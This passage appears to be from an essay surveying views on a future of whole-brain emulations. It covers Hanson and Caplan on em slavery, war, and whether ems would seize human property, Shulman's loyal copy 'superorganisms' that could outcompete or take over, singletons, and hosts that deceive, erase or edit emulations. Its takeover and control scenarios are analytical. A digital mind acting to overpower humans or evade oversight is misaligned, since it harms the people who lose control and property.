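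### What the history of slavery suggests

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan thinks that a large majority of emulations would in effect be slaves. Caplan (2016) argues that most humans would not see emulations as human, and that humans would at first choose whom to copy and the circumstances in which the copies woke. Employers could select docile people. They could also run a few dozen test copies under threat of death to find out how much each could do, then demand the same from every other copy on pain of torture. This would solve a master's usual problem of not knowing how hard his slaves could work. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he does not think this future would be bad.

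In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson replies by reviewing the economics of slavery. He separates full control, where the owner dictates every action and uses pain freely, from looser arrangements, where slaves decide how to do the work and keep some of what they earn, or are mostly free but owe a debt. Full control suited galleys, mines and cotton fields, and he accepts that plantation slaves probably produced more under threat of pain. Owners used looser arrangements for complex jobs, where a resentful worker can do a lot of damage unnoticed. Most emulations would have complex jobs, and Hanson thinks ordinary debt would motivate them well enough.

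He also points out that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common. He puts them at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and about 0.3% of the world population today. Hansen (2016) objected to his treatment of indentured servitude as temporary slavery, and knew of no historian who considers the two equivalent.

Caplan's best counterexample is the Soviet nuclear scientists, who did very complex work under coercion. Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan himself accepts that Soviet and Nazi slaves were normally unproductive. That is a fair reply about averages, but an owner of emulations could look for one brilliant person who worked well under threat and copy her.

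Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubts that owners could supervise their emulations. If a human checked on fast emulations once a day, three or four years would pass for the emulations between checks. The owner would gradually lose control of the work, and firms that gave their emulated managers more freedom would do better. McCluskey expects those managers to have as much empathy for their workers as human managers do. But plantation overseers were human too, so such empathy is not much of a guarantee that workers would be treated well.

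Hanson's remaining argument is that the first emulations would be successful people who had consented to a destructive scan because they did not expect to become slaves. This supports his view for the early period, but Hanson concedes that attitudes could change. He also concedes that if the law allowed slavery and one productive emulation were enslaved, copies of that one person could fill every slave's job. In a 2016 reply on Econlib, the economics site where Caplan wrote, he says he was "careful not to claim that ems would not be slaves" and claimed only that there is no good reason to expect most of them to be.

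People also disagree about whether emulations that must work to survive would be slaves. One blog reader held that an emulation is a slave, whatever its contract says, if its host will delete it for not working, because the host rather than hunger would kill it. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson insists that earning a low wage is "just not like being a slave", since most people in history were poor and free. Both could be right about different cases. Ines is a poor tenant if she can take her saved state and her savings to another host, but it is hard to see how she is free if she can't.

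### War between emulation cities

Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few very large city-states. He thinks poverty would make war between them more likely but age would make it less likely, since most emulations would have decades of experience and older people prefer peace to excitement. The size of the cities would probably mean fewer small wars but more big ones. Emulations with backups need not fear death in battle, but they would still fear the destruction of the hardware and wealth they live on. Hanson expects war to remain rare, but he doesn't say how much each factor matters.

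In 1994 Robin Hanson saw no clear military consequences apart from the general dangers of rapid change. An army of backed-up soldiers would lose only bodies and computers in a defeat, but he regarded this as cheap labour applied to fighting, and we can infer little from it about whether attack is cheaper than defence. He worried more about a sudden transition. Delay would give the supporting technologies time to mature and make the eventual change more abrupt, so he wanted emulation research to go faster.

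Fear of destruction restrains a city that would have to bomb its neighbour much more than one that can take over the neighbour's computers intact, which is the danger Eckersley and Sandberg emphasise. Hanson's optimism about war therefore also depends on good computer security.

War also matters to Hanson's view of slavery, because his review found that most slaves in history came from war, and he lists fewer wars and stronger states among the reasons slavery declined. A victorious city could capture the saved states of its enemy's best engineers, who had not volunteered. Hanson also disputes Carl Shulman's argument that groups of loyal copies would overpower everyone else.

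### Would humans keep what they own?

Humans in this future could not live on wages. In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines first raise human wages by making workers more productive, then lower them by taking over most jobs. People would need to own shares, land, patents or other assets. In his 2012 talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson points out that a small amount would be enough if it grew as fast as the economy. If it doubled every month, $10,000 would become about $41 million in a year. Humans would grow richer even as their share of the world's wealth shrank.

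Emulations could presumably take humans' property by force. Hanson compares humans to today's retirees, who produce little and own a lot. Workers could kill retirees and take their property, but they don't, partly because doing so would threaten the institutions that everyone else relies on. His 1994 essay makes a similar point about short people, who could kill the tall but don't, because another group, such as blond people, might be next and because some of their best friends are tall.

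Robin Hanson concludes that shared law matters more than shared values. In *Prefer law to values*, he compares choosing a future to choosing a country to retire to, where a sensible person asks whether the locals respect property, not how they answer surveys about values. *Seek Peace, Not Values* recommends that humans and emulations live intermingled, and that the same institutions keep the peace among emulations and between emulations and humans.

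The obvious objection is that if emulations could use a human's land much better than he does, and he produces nothing they want, they are better off taking it whenever they would gain more than they lose by the theft. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that this assumes one strong party facing one weak one. Under law, a very large group commits itself to siding with the victim. A would-be robber has to recruit a majority of the powerful before anyone reports him, and everyone he approaches risks punishment for listening. Those who join must also wonder whether the new majority will rob them next.

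Both deterrents could work even among creatures that do not care about humans. But according to the same post, they are weaker when a clear line separates the victims from everyone else. If everyone can see where the robbery would stop, the conspirators need less secret planning and have less reason to fear being next. "Biological humans only" is about as clear a line as anyone could draw. The line is a little less clear in Hanson's forecast, because retired emulations would also be slow, idle and dependent on old savings, and most working emulations could expect to join them. Working emulations would therefore have good reason to defend the property of the slow, though they could still make an exception for humans.

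Recent writers have made related arguments about AI. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive expects AIs that own property under the same law as humans to see any seizure of human property as a threat to themselves. Salib and Goldstein (2026) would let AIs make contracts and hold property. They use game theory to argue that without these rights, humans and AIs are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best strategy is to disable the other even though conflict would badly harm both. Trade gives each side a reason to want the other to survive, but that reason is weaker in Hanson's future, where humans have little to sell except their property.

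The temptation would also be greatest early on, because humans would own nearly everything when the first emulations began running. Their share would become too small to be worth a political crisis only later, and Hanson's analysis mostly concerns that later period. In the early period, humans would still control many of the computers and courts, which would protect them somewhat but also give badly treated emulations a reason to revolt.

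Property can also be taken through politics. A participant in the discussion of Bostrom's book noted that less efficient groups would have to defend their resources against political pressure and persuasion as well as force and hacking. Emulations' speed would make this much harder for humans. While a human landowner slept for eight hours, emulations running at a thousand times his speed would have eleven months to propose a tax on idle land, debate it and pass it. If the law gave him thirty days to appeal but counted them in emulation time, he would have 43 minutes. He could hire a fast emulation, perhaps a copy of himself, to look after his interests, but it would have years of its own time to act unsupervised between their conversations.

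## The view that groups of loyal copies would overpower individuals

Hanson relies on contracts and courts because he expects even copies of the same person to have separate interests. Carl Shulman thinks the most successful emulations might hardly need such institutions among themselves, because they would belong to groups whose members all want the same things. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, calls such a group a superorganism. Its members are related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. In a talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared these groups to social insects. He expects them to outcompete emulations who care mainly about themselves, first in business and then in rivalry between countries.

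### What a group gains by deleting its members

Shulman starts from the fact that people work much better at some times than others. They get tired, distracted and bored, and do nothing useful while asleep. Ines's company could save her state regularly, find the moment she was sharpest, and give each small job to a short-lived copy of her from that moment.

Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Hanson's short-lived copies triple the work that a computer does, because they skip sixteen hours of rest a day. If Ines averages 60% of her best over a working day, copies that are always at their best raise the gain to fivefold. For a longer job, such as work on a bridge, Ines could first study the plans. The company would then save her again, and copies of that version would each do one small part of the work.

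A group can make that gain only once, but experiments on copies could keep bringing new ones. The group could teach thousands or millions of copies of Ines the same subject in different ways and make the next generation from the best performers. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes, hoping that a few alterations would make the copies more productive. Some discoveries would help any emulation, but the more there were that worked only on Ines, the further a group of her copies could pull ahead.

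Eckersley and Sandberg fear that experiments like these would let a mind's values drift while its abilities improved. Shulman answers that the group could also test copies for loyalty, putting them through long psychological examinations and staged temptations while monitoring their software directly. Whatever the group learned about one copy's motives would, at first, apply to every other copy started from the same saved state.

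The copies' loyalty would hold only at first, because experience changes people. Members would therefore agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies. If the group started a thousand guards from a thoroughly tested state, it would know what they all wanted, and it would replace them before their goals changed.

### Who would agree to this

Most people would object to being ended at five o'clock so that a fresher version of them could take the next shift, but Shulman thinks enough people would accept it. Some agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity. On that view, if Ines ends tonight and a copy saved last night carries on, she has lost a day, much as if she had been too drunk to remember it.

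Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. He acknowledges that the question was only about a successor. A short-lived copy of Ines would have to accept something harder, which is her own end for the sake of copies who had split off earlier and had not lived through her day.

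Others might regard deletion as death and accept it for a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

Even a selfish founder would have a reason to make her copies loyal to one another. Suppose Ines cares only about her own future selves, and tomorrow she will split into two. Today she cares equally about both, so she does not want either to gain something if the other would lose more. She does best to change herself before the split so that each copy will care about the other's interests as much as her own.

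Very few willing people would be enough, since employers could copy them as often as they liked. Bryan Caplan's prediction that employers would choose docile people, which he also makes in an Econlib review of Hanson's book, fits this part of the argument. But he expects the copies to serve human owners, and in a later Econlib post he sees no reason for such emulations to form clans. If he is right, Shulman's self-sacrificing groups could still exist, but they would pursue the aims of the company or government that owned them.

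### How competition would favour loyal groups

If Hanson is right about wages, most emulations will earn little more than the cost of their hardware, so a small advantage will decide who gets to run. Suppose a computer rents for $10 a year and Ines, an emulation, can earn $11 on it. A loyal group that gets 20% more work out of the same computer earns $13.20, so it can offer the owner $12. Ines cannot match that and has to stop, or slow down and live on her savings. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could dominate an unregulated market and make up most of the emulation population.

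Loyalty would also help a group recover the cost of its experiments. In the earlier case, Ines's clan spends $2 million on training. If any trained copy could make more copies and hire them out, the price of their labor would fall close to the cost of hardware, and the clan would never recover the money. Patents and copyright might prevent this, but Shulman expects that enforcing them on minds would be very difficult, both ethically and practically. Copies who shared the clan's aims would not undercut the clan this way, even without a legal threat, and the clan could spend the profits on more experiments.

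A government could ban the experiments or the deletions. Shulman thinks such rules might be enforceable within one country, but would slow its economy and put it at a disadvantage against countries without them. If two economies start out equal, and one doubles every four weeks while the other, with stricter rules, doubles every five, the first will be six times as large after a year. The stricter country would then have to drop its rules or accept the other country's growing influence, and with a large enough lead the other country might be able to disarm it.

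This part of the argument depends heavily on very fast growth. Caplan says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate of the world economy. If one country grew by 6% a year and the other by 5%, the leader would need about 190 years to become six times as large as the other. That would give the slower country plenty of time to negotiate, form alliances or copy its rival's methods.

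If growth is fast, a group may do better to wait before attacking. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that a race to outgrow rivals may be more likely than an early, hard-fought attack, because coercion becomes easy once one side is overwhelmingly stronger. They also point out that a group with members in several countries might survive anything a single government did to it.

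### A war that kills nine in ten

In Shulman's best-known example, two powers each have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants care mainly about themselves, a 90% chance of death makes the attack a disaster for them even though their side would win. For a superorganism, the loss would be no worse than its routine deletion of copies. It would use the spoils of war to build new hardware and start new copies.

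The recovery time would depend on the growth rate. For example, a power that fell from a million emulations to 100,000 would have to grow tenfold, or double about 3.3 times, to recover. If the economy doubles every month, as Hanson assumes, this would take a little over three months. At 6% growth a year, about twice the present world rate, it would take about forty years. Both figures assume that enough chip factories and power stations survive for growth to continue at its old pace.

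A superorganism that recovers quickly from a war may still have been better off not attacking. In the time it took to get back to one million members, it would have grown to ten million if it had stayed at peace. The war could still be worthwhile if land or energy would soon have limited growth and victory gave the attacker both powers' share of it. It could also make sense if the rival was about to strike first.

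A third power would change the calculation even more. If it began the same size as the other two and stayed out of the war, the attacker would be left with a tenth as many emulations as the third power and would be too weak to resist it. The example therefore fits a world with two great powers much better than a world with several. A group that values its hardware also has a reason to prefer a deal to a fight, as in bargaining models of war, because fighting could destroy some of that hardware.

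Backups would also narrow the gap between the two societies. If Ines regarded being restarted as survival, a backup would mean that she faced a 90% chance of a long wait rather than death. But the survivors would have to use scarce new hardware to restart her instead of copying themselves. She would therefore have a strong interest in a contract that obliged them to restart her, and in a court that would still exist afterwards to enforce it.

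Even with these limits, the example shows a real weakness in deterrence, because a threat to kill a country's people works less well if neither the people nor their rulers mind the deaths very much. Bostrom and Shulman restate the point more cautiously. They say some superorganisms, depending on their motives, might have an advantage in war as long as the group could recover and go on to achieve more of its aims. They see the same difficulty in criminal law. A member who expects to end that night has little to fear from prison, so the law might have to penalise the group's goals or whoever created its members. A rival country could try something similar by threatening the factories and saved states the group needed to recover.

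### Why secure computers would not stop this

Perfect computer security would stop Eckersley and Sandberg's conquering hackers, but Shulman's superorganism would lose very little, because it pays its rent, keeps its contracts and deletes only members who have agreed to it. Security would prevent anyone from stealing an individual emulation, but it would not oblige a host to renew that emulation's lease when someone else offers more.

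The group could take over through lawful growth alone. If everyone else's computing power doubled once a month while the group's grew by 1.2 doublings a month, a group that began with 1% of the world's computing power would have more than half after about 33 months. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that rivals never learn the group's methods. But good security would help the group keep those methods secret, protect its best saved states from pirates, and keep outsiders from seeing its experiments.

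The war example doesn't depend on hacking either. Missiles destroy computers even if their software is secure, and the attacker has the advantage because its members mind the losses so little.

Insecure computers might do more harm to a superorganism than to a mixed population. Bostrom and Shulman note that someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them until he found a psychological weakness, then use it against the whole clan. A thief who stole one saved state of a loyal guard could try a million lies on her in private. Once he found a lie that worked, it would probably work on every guard started from that state. The group can trust its members because they are the same, but that sameness also gives it a strong reason to want secure computers.

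### Inspectors whom both sides could trust

If Shulman is right, copies with stable, known loyalties could also make treaties much easier to enforce. Suppose copies of Ines run one country and copies of Omar run another, and both countries want to ban dangerous experiments on emulations. Each fears the other will cheat, but neither wants to admit foreign inspectors who might be spies.

Shulman proposes sending joint teams that each include copies of both Ines and Omar. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering. All the members can examine the same incoming data, and each has an independent way to alert the outside world to a violation. Their messages must be public, and short enough to leave little room for hidden codes. The team also returns regularly to an earlier saved state, so its members forget any military secrets they have seen. Hanson's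 police copy forgets in a similar way, but Shulman's teams include a witness from each side.

Bostrom and Shulman later considered giving such work to "treaty bots", artificial minds built to enforce an agreement. Two rivals could build one together, but the more skilled rival might hide a flaw that the other could not find. The less skilled side could instead build the bot and let the more skilled side inspect it, provided the less skilled side can build one that is good enough. Joint teams of copies have the same weakness as Hanson's safe, since somebody has to supply the computer. A superorganism could win a market or a war even if secure computers were uncommon, but nobody could trust its inspectors unless they ran on a secure computer.

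With enough of these agreements, the parties could become a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. It could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship, and it could contain many kinds of people pursuing different goals. Bostrom also counts a world in which everyone shares fundamentally the same values as a singleton.

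Superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create because they could staff one. Shulman imagines billions of copies of a few saved states filling an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents. Fresh copies would regularly replace the old ones, so the staff's opinions would never change. He writes that such a staff could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

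The same feature would make either outcome last. Today, a country with a ruinous government may lose ground to its competitors, face invasion, watch its people emigrate or learn from a happier neighbour. Bostrom points out that none of these remedies exists when there is only one government. Reformers also could not hope for a more sympathetic next generation of police, because the same minds would be used again. Even a liberal constitution might become very hard to amend if its guards kept the political opinions they had when they were saved.

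People might accept that risk because constant upheaval would be dangerous too. Caplan calculates that if emulations live through millennia in one human year, and each generation has a 0.5% chance of seizing humans' property, humans face about a 40% chance of losing it each year. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace. Shulman also worries that under unrestrained competition, groups that refused risky changes to their minds would lose to groups that accepted them. Eventually, he fears, the survivors would retain little that people value. Under a singleton, everyone could refuse such changes without falling behind.

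Superorganisms might themselves lose those values before they formed a singleton. Shulman therefore recommends choosing, testing and educating the first emulations very carefully, so that the groups that grow from them have decent motives. That seems sensible, but it works only if decent people control the choice. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that some kind of singleton will eventually form, though he adds that wider use of cryptography could hinder those that rely on strong central control.

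### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 post on Overcoming Bias. He agrees that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war. But he argues that groups can get most of those gains without shared values, and he thinks sharing values would have bigger drawbacks than Shulman supposes.

Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that a group could easily install in all its members. He doubts that anyone can separate values so neatly from the rest of a large mind. As different parts of a group adapted to different circumstances, their values would probably change, and finding and correcting the changes could take a lot of effort. He points out that values are more unified within one brain than within a family, and more unified within a firm than within a nation. Even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly.

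The historical pattern is weaker evidence about copies than about ordinary people, who differ from birth. A thousand copies of Ines would agree on almost everything at first. A reader of the blog made the better objection that shared values help only if they are the right ones. If a thousand copies of a selfish person share his values, each will put itself ahead of the others. But Shulman's groups would test for such selfishness, so the more serious question is what happens to loyal copies after ten years of separate work.

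Shulman would delete them long before then, and Hanson replies that this would badly reduce innovation. Workers learn about their customers, tools and suppliers on the job. Copies assigned to different jobs would learn different things, and it may not be easy to merge them into one mind with all their knowledge. If the group kept only the copy that was best on average, that copy might be much worse at each job than a specialist. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes, Hanson expects most innovation to consist of many small improvements that people make while working. A group that deleted its workers every evening would lose much of this, apart from what they had time to write down.

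This objection weakens Shulman's argument but doesn't defeat it. He allows for saving a copy's state again after it has learned something, so a group could keep a separate line of copies for each trade. The lines would have longer to drift apart, however. The outcome depends on whether useful skills build up faster than loyalties change, and nobody has evidence about that in emulations. If Ines could learn a trade in a year and stay loyal for ten, the group could have both her skill and her loyalty. Many people learn a trade without changing their deepest commitments, but those commitments rarely include a willingness to be deleted, as the copies' loyalty would.

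Hanson also argues that evolution and culture have long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams. If they have already done this well, pushing people closer to perfect loyalty would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. That may be so, but evolution could never restart a loyal worker each morning, and doing so doesn't require altering the worker's mind.

Hanson responds more directly to Shulman's case with his argument about contracts. Farmers who could not grow enough on their own land have long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers often displaced them, without any devotion to a common cause. Emulations could go further and agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. Ines could accept that her copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. Hanson and Shulman agree that an emulation economy would delete copies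 routinely. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that some of Hanson's spurs would exist for just a couple of subjective hours.

With contracts of this kind, an ordinary company could get most of the benefit of reusing Ines at her best. It might still have trouble with a copy who regretted the bargain near the end of a shift, because the host could switch her off on time but could not make her care about her last hour's work. Loyal copies would have an advantage there, though perhaps not enough to drive every other kind of emulation out of business.

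Hanson adds that loyal groups would need property rights anyway, since members of other clans could still steal from them or enslave them. Once courts and police existed for that purpose, using them inside the clan too would take few resources compared with maintaining strongly shared values. This is a good answer to the claim that loyalty saves a group the cost of law, but it does not address the war example, because two powers that can destroy each other have no court above them. Hanson quotes that example to illustrate what coordination can gain and does not reply to it separately.

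Contracts could extend this danger beyond superorganisms. If emulations can agree to the terms of their lives in advance, a government could create only citizens who had accepted a high risk of dying in a war. They would need no special devotion to a group, since they might prefer a short and fairly pleasant life to none. The government could then withstand a 90% loss almost as easily as a superorganism could.

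Hanson concludes that emulation organisations may be somewhat larger than today's, but not large enough to include a whole civilisation. He expects all the workers in some range of jobs to be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and accepts that this would help them coordinate a little better. In another Overcoming Bias post he argues that modern economies grew rich partly by suppressing family clans, which favoured their own members and discouraged people from moving to new places and jobs. Firms and cities of emulations would have the same reason to avoid relying on any one clan.

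A reader of that post suggested that a clan could keep its goals fixed but trade skills with outsiders, much as genetically identical bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. The clan would then be both loyal and flexible, but it would have to separate a mind's goals from its skills, which Hanson doubts anyone can do.

Hanson's points about innovation and nepotism are persuasive about firms, which have to please customers and keep up with competitors, but less so about an army or a secret police force. A ruler does not need his guards to be inventive or to know the market, as long as they obey him until the end of the shift. An enemy who fooled one guard could fool the next in the same way, but the ruler could update the saved state they are copied from now and then. A tyrant would need little beyond what Hanson already expects, which is that rulers will put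 short-lived copies of themselves in positions of trust.

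## The view that emulations have most to fear from whoever runs them

The thieves, rival cities and loyal clans in the other three views all threaten Ines from outside the computer she runs on. Her host controls that computer, so it can pause her, erase her, copy her, slow her down, edit her or lie to her without breaking into anything. In *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski argues that emulations, which he calls "sims", could depend on other people as completely as very small children do, and for their whole lives. If he is right, security that only keeps strangers out does not protect emulations from the main danger.

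### What a host can do without breaking in

Anders Sandberg, in a passage Chomanski quotes from the 2014 paper *Ethics of brain emulations*, points out that anybody with access to the system can erase or change the software and data that make up an emulation. The emulation's survival depends on hardware it may not control, and it may be unable to detect some violations, such as an illicit copy.

A host could erase only an emulation's recent memories. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes "partial deaths", in which an emulation takes a risk, dies and is restored from a backup without its latest memories. He thinks these may not be as bad as ordinary death, which seems reasonable if the emulation chose the risk. But a host could use the same procedure to control an emulation. Suppose Ines discovers on Thursday that her host has been withholding her letters, and she stops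 work. The host deletes her and runs her backup from Monday. Ines goes back to work with no memory of what she discovered, and if the host also sets back the dates she sees, she has no reason to suspect anything.

A host could also harm Ines just by changing the speed at which she runs. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports a 2013 talk in which Sandberg raised the question of "time-rate rights", meaning a right to live in real time to deal properly with people outside. At a thousandth of natural speed, Ines would have less than two days of her own time before a five-year limit on suing her host ran out. Running her too fast could also isolate her. At a hundred times natural speed, she would wait fifty days for a reply her sister sent after twelve hours. Ines therefore needs a speed that suits the people she has to reach, but her host chooses it.

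Whoever runs an emulation could go further by deceiving it and editing its mind. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, built around 2080 by a company named OpenMind. She combines the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not a copy of any one person, but she has at least the mental abilities of a normal adult. To make sure her goals are safe before it sells her services, the company repeatedly tricks her into believing that she has escaped, watches what she does, then erases her memory and adjusts her mind if it dislikes the result.

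OpenMind finds that Emma does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday, so it keeps returning her to productive states like this. It removes unwanted patterns of thought, partly by making her anxious or afraid whenever they occur. After about ten million subjective years of this, which take just under two calendar years, customers can hire her for a limited range of tasks.

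Bradley and Saad count ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma, including deceiving her, brainwashing her, making her work unpaid and denying her any say in the rules she lives under. They want to show how easily a developer could do such things while trying to make a new kind of mind safe, though they do not predict that a typical emulation would go through all of them. No hacker appears in the story, and OpenMind's excellent security affects Emma mainly by stopping her from leaving.

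Early hosts might not know how to remove a single belief from Ines, but any host that can run her can also pause, delete, copy and restart her. With those powers alone, a patient host could deceive her quite well by testing its lies on fresh copies of her.

### How a secure computer can hide abuse

Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could create, imprison, mistreat, copy or murder digital minds inside a single computer without being seen. They conclude that society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house such minds, including privately owned machines, and they suggest something like the services that protect children from abuse. They also note that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

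When a host encrypts its disks to keep out thieves, the police can't read them either. The firewall that protects an emulation from pirates can also stop it from calling for help, and if it smuggles a message to a newspaper, the host will treat the message as a data breach.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emulation named Ines runs on a poorly secured host. Each year there is a 5% risk that thieves will steal her and a 20% risk that a hacker or an unhappy employee will reveal how the host treats her. Better security cuts both risks by 90%. If the host treats her well, she is safer. If it is cruel, the average wait before anyone finds out rises from five years to fifty. Security can therefore help some emulations and harm others, depending on how their hosts treat them.

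In the passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg recommends strict privacy for emulations and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, because that hardware is in a sense their body. He adds that encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant hardware might help, though that depends on whether a machine's contents can be kept secret from the people who operate it.

Owning the computer she runs on would improve Ines's position, because a company that copied or edited her would be interfering with her property. But the computer would still be in someone else's building and use their electricity. The landlord could switch her off even if he couldn't read her mind. She couldn't object while switched off, so she would need someone outside to do it for her.

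### Why good hosts are not enough

Chomanski begins with another philosopher's definition of vulnerability. One person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, only he can provide it, and he is free to withhold it. Ines, an emulation, needs processor time, only her host can provide it, and the host may be free to refuse for any reason. Chomanski treats each condition as a matter of degree. Ines becomes less vulnerable if several independent hosts would take her, if processor time matters less to her, or if rules limit the reasons hosts can have for refusing.

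Adults often make themselves vulnerable to others, such as a spouse, a friend or the pilot of a plane. Chomanski answers that they can usually survive without their friends, and that even the passenger chose to board, whereas a sim cannot agree to its own creation. The point about consent fits a newly designed mind better than it fits Ines, who remembers volunteering for the scan. In a footnote, Chomanski allows that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could arrange protection for their emulated lives in advance. But Ines's memory of such an arrangement would be little help if a copy of her woke up on the computer of someone who had never signed it.

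He then uses a thought experiment about a man called Balthasar. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also implant a device that lets only Balthasar alter the child's personality, intelligence and moods by remote control, or kill the child instantly. Otherwise, the embryo will probably never develop.

Chomanski thinks it is permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it if everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires. If people there care only about themselves and often enjoy hurting others, both would do wrong. The child is equally vulnerable in both worlds, so Chomanski concludes that whether creating such a being is permissible depends more on how people are likely to use their power than on the vulnerability itself.

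Chomanski assumes that most people are neither saints nor sadists but mainly look after their own interests. He therefore treats protecting emulations as a problem of institutional design more than of individual ethics. A scientist's good intentions give an emulation little security when the next person to control the computer may not share them. His argument also gives a scientist, however kind she intends to be, a strong reason not to start an emulation if no institution yet exists to deter mistreatment.

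Chomanski rejects a complete absence of rules. He also rejects a complete ban, because it would sacrifice any benefits and might create a black market. A middle course is to license the people who create emulations, monitor them and punish abuse. He doubts that a single authority would do this well, because its officials would be as self-interested as everyone else. Companies that stood to gain money or prestige from emulation would try to influence who got a licence.

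He looks for evidence in institutions that already protect vulnerable people. He reports that several studies found mandatory reporting and investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing. He also finds little solid evidence that review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, protect those subjects effectively. Sandberg's legal and technical safeguards face the same difficulty, since ordinary people would have to introduce and enforce them. Giving citizens the power to challenge bad rules might help, but most voters know little about policy and might not care enough about emulations to learn.

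This evidence is weaker than it looks. A study of reporting rules and investigations doesn't show how children would fare if abusing them were legal. And if researchers have no workable way to measure review boards, they can't tell whether the boards are failing. These criticisms don't refute Bostrom and Shulman's proposal for a protective service, but its resemblance to an existing institution doesn't show that it would work.

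### Could emulations buy their own protection?

Chomanski prefers to let emulations choose their protectors, who would then have a selfish reason to treat them well. Assuming that emulations can earn an income, they could pay companies that compete to protect them from abuse. Each company would have a reason to monitor how well its rivals protected their customers, because poorly protected emulations might switch to it. Emulations could also choose their citizenship at will, so countries would compete to treat them well in return for their taxes.

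A secret laboratory might escape both. Chomanski replies that secrecy would be a problem for any system of protection, and that it would be hard to keep because running emulations would probably take many staff and a lot of resources. Protection companies would also have a financial reason to find hidden laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use. He calls his proposals schematic. He also worries that countries might compete to attract research by narrowing what counts as abuse, and is not sure how to prevent this.

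Competition among hosts would probably help emulations who can already talk to outsiders and spend their own money, because a host that mistreated them could damage its reputation and lose customers. An emulation held captive by her host has no contact with outsiders and no income. A company might rescue her in the hope that she would pay afterwards, but her captor could pay the company now not to rescue her.

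An emulation also can't leave a bad host as completely as a tenant can leave a bad landlord, because the host may keep a copy of her. When Ines moves, she sends a copy of herself to the new host, and the old host is then supposed to delete what remains. If it secretly keeps a saved state, it can run another Ines, and competition between hosts protects her much less than the one who left. To find that copy, somebody would need the power to inspect the old host's machines without its consent, which is the kind of central power that Chomanski hoped to rely on less.

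### What happens when people cannot resist

A participant in an online discussion in 2025 doubted that governments would protect emulations from server owners for long. The owners of private servers could do whatever they liked to the emulations on them without anyone noticing. A government could prevent this by inspecting the servers. But the participant argued that governments respect people's rights partly because people could overthrow them, which emulations on private servers could not do. Even if a government protected emulations at first, its policies would gradually shift towards the interests of those able to influence it. The participant thought the same would happen to biological humans if governments had armies of autonomous drones.

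The other side in that discussion replied that nobody can predict an emulation society in such detail. They expected people to work hard on a plan once emulation looked practical, and thought the first emulations could shape the society's laws and customs. Both would be well worth doing, but the argument is that later governments may have no reason to keep the early laws, even if those laws are good. Good early laws alone therefore do not answer it.

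A better reply is that hosts need willing workers. Robin Hanson thinks complex work goes badly under close coercion. If he is right, emulations have some leverage, because they can refuse to do such work well. In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a piece of fiction, an emulation named LoadBear uses this leverage by committing in advance to work only for hosts who give him uncensored contact with at least one of several outside bodies, such as the Government of Canada.

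LoadBear made the commitment before anyone copied him, so a host cannot undo it by returning to an earlier saved state. Ines's strike on Thursday had no such protection. The host could still fake the contact. Even if LoadBear demanded a cryptographically signed message, the program that checked the signature would also run on the host's computer. The FAQ relies partly on outside law, since it warns that anyone who runs LoadBear in secret could face charges ranging from copyright infringement to genocide.

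The host might also use the docile workers that Caplan expects employers to select and copy. Bostrom and Shulman warn that even the informed consent of such workers is not a reliable safeguard, especially when someone has engineered it. The value of emulations' work may protect difficult emulations with rare skills, but it also gives a host a reason to replace them.

Friends, relatives and other clan members outside might also protect captive emulations, but a host could hide the captives or how it treats them. Free copies of Ines would know exactly how she would feel about captivity, and 100,000 of them could refuse to work for any host that did not admit inspectors. That would be real political power, and the captive would not have to do anything herself. But they could not help a secret copy they did not know existed. If they knew about her and asked to speak to her, the host could keep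 one well-treated copy to answer their calls.

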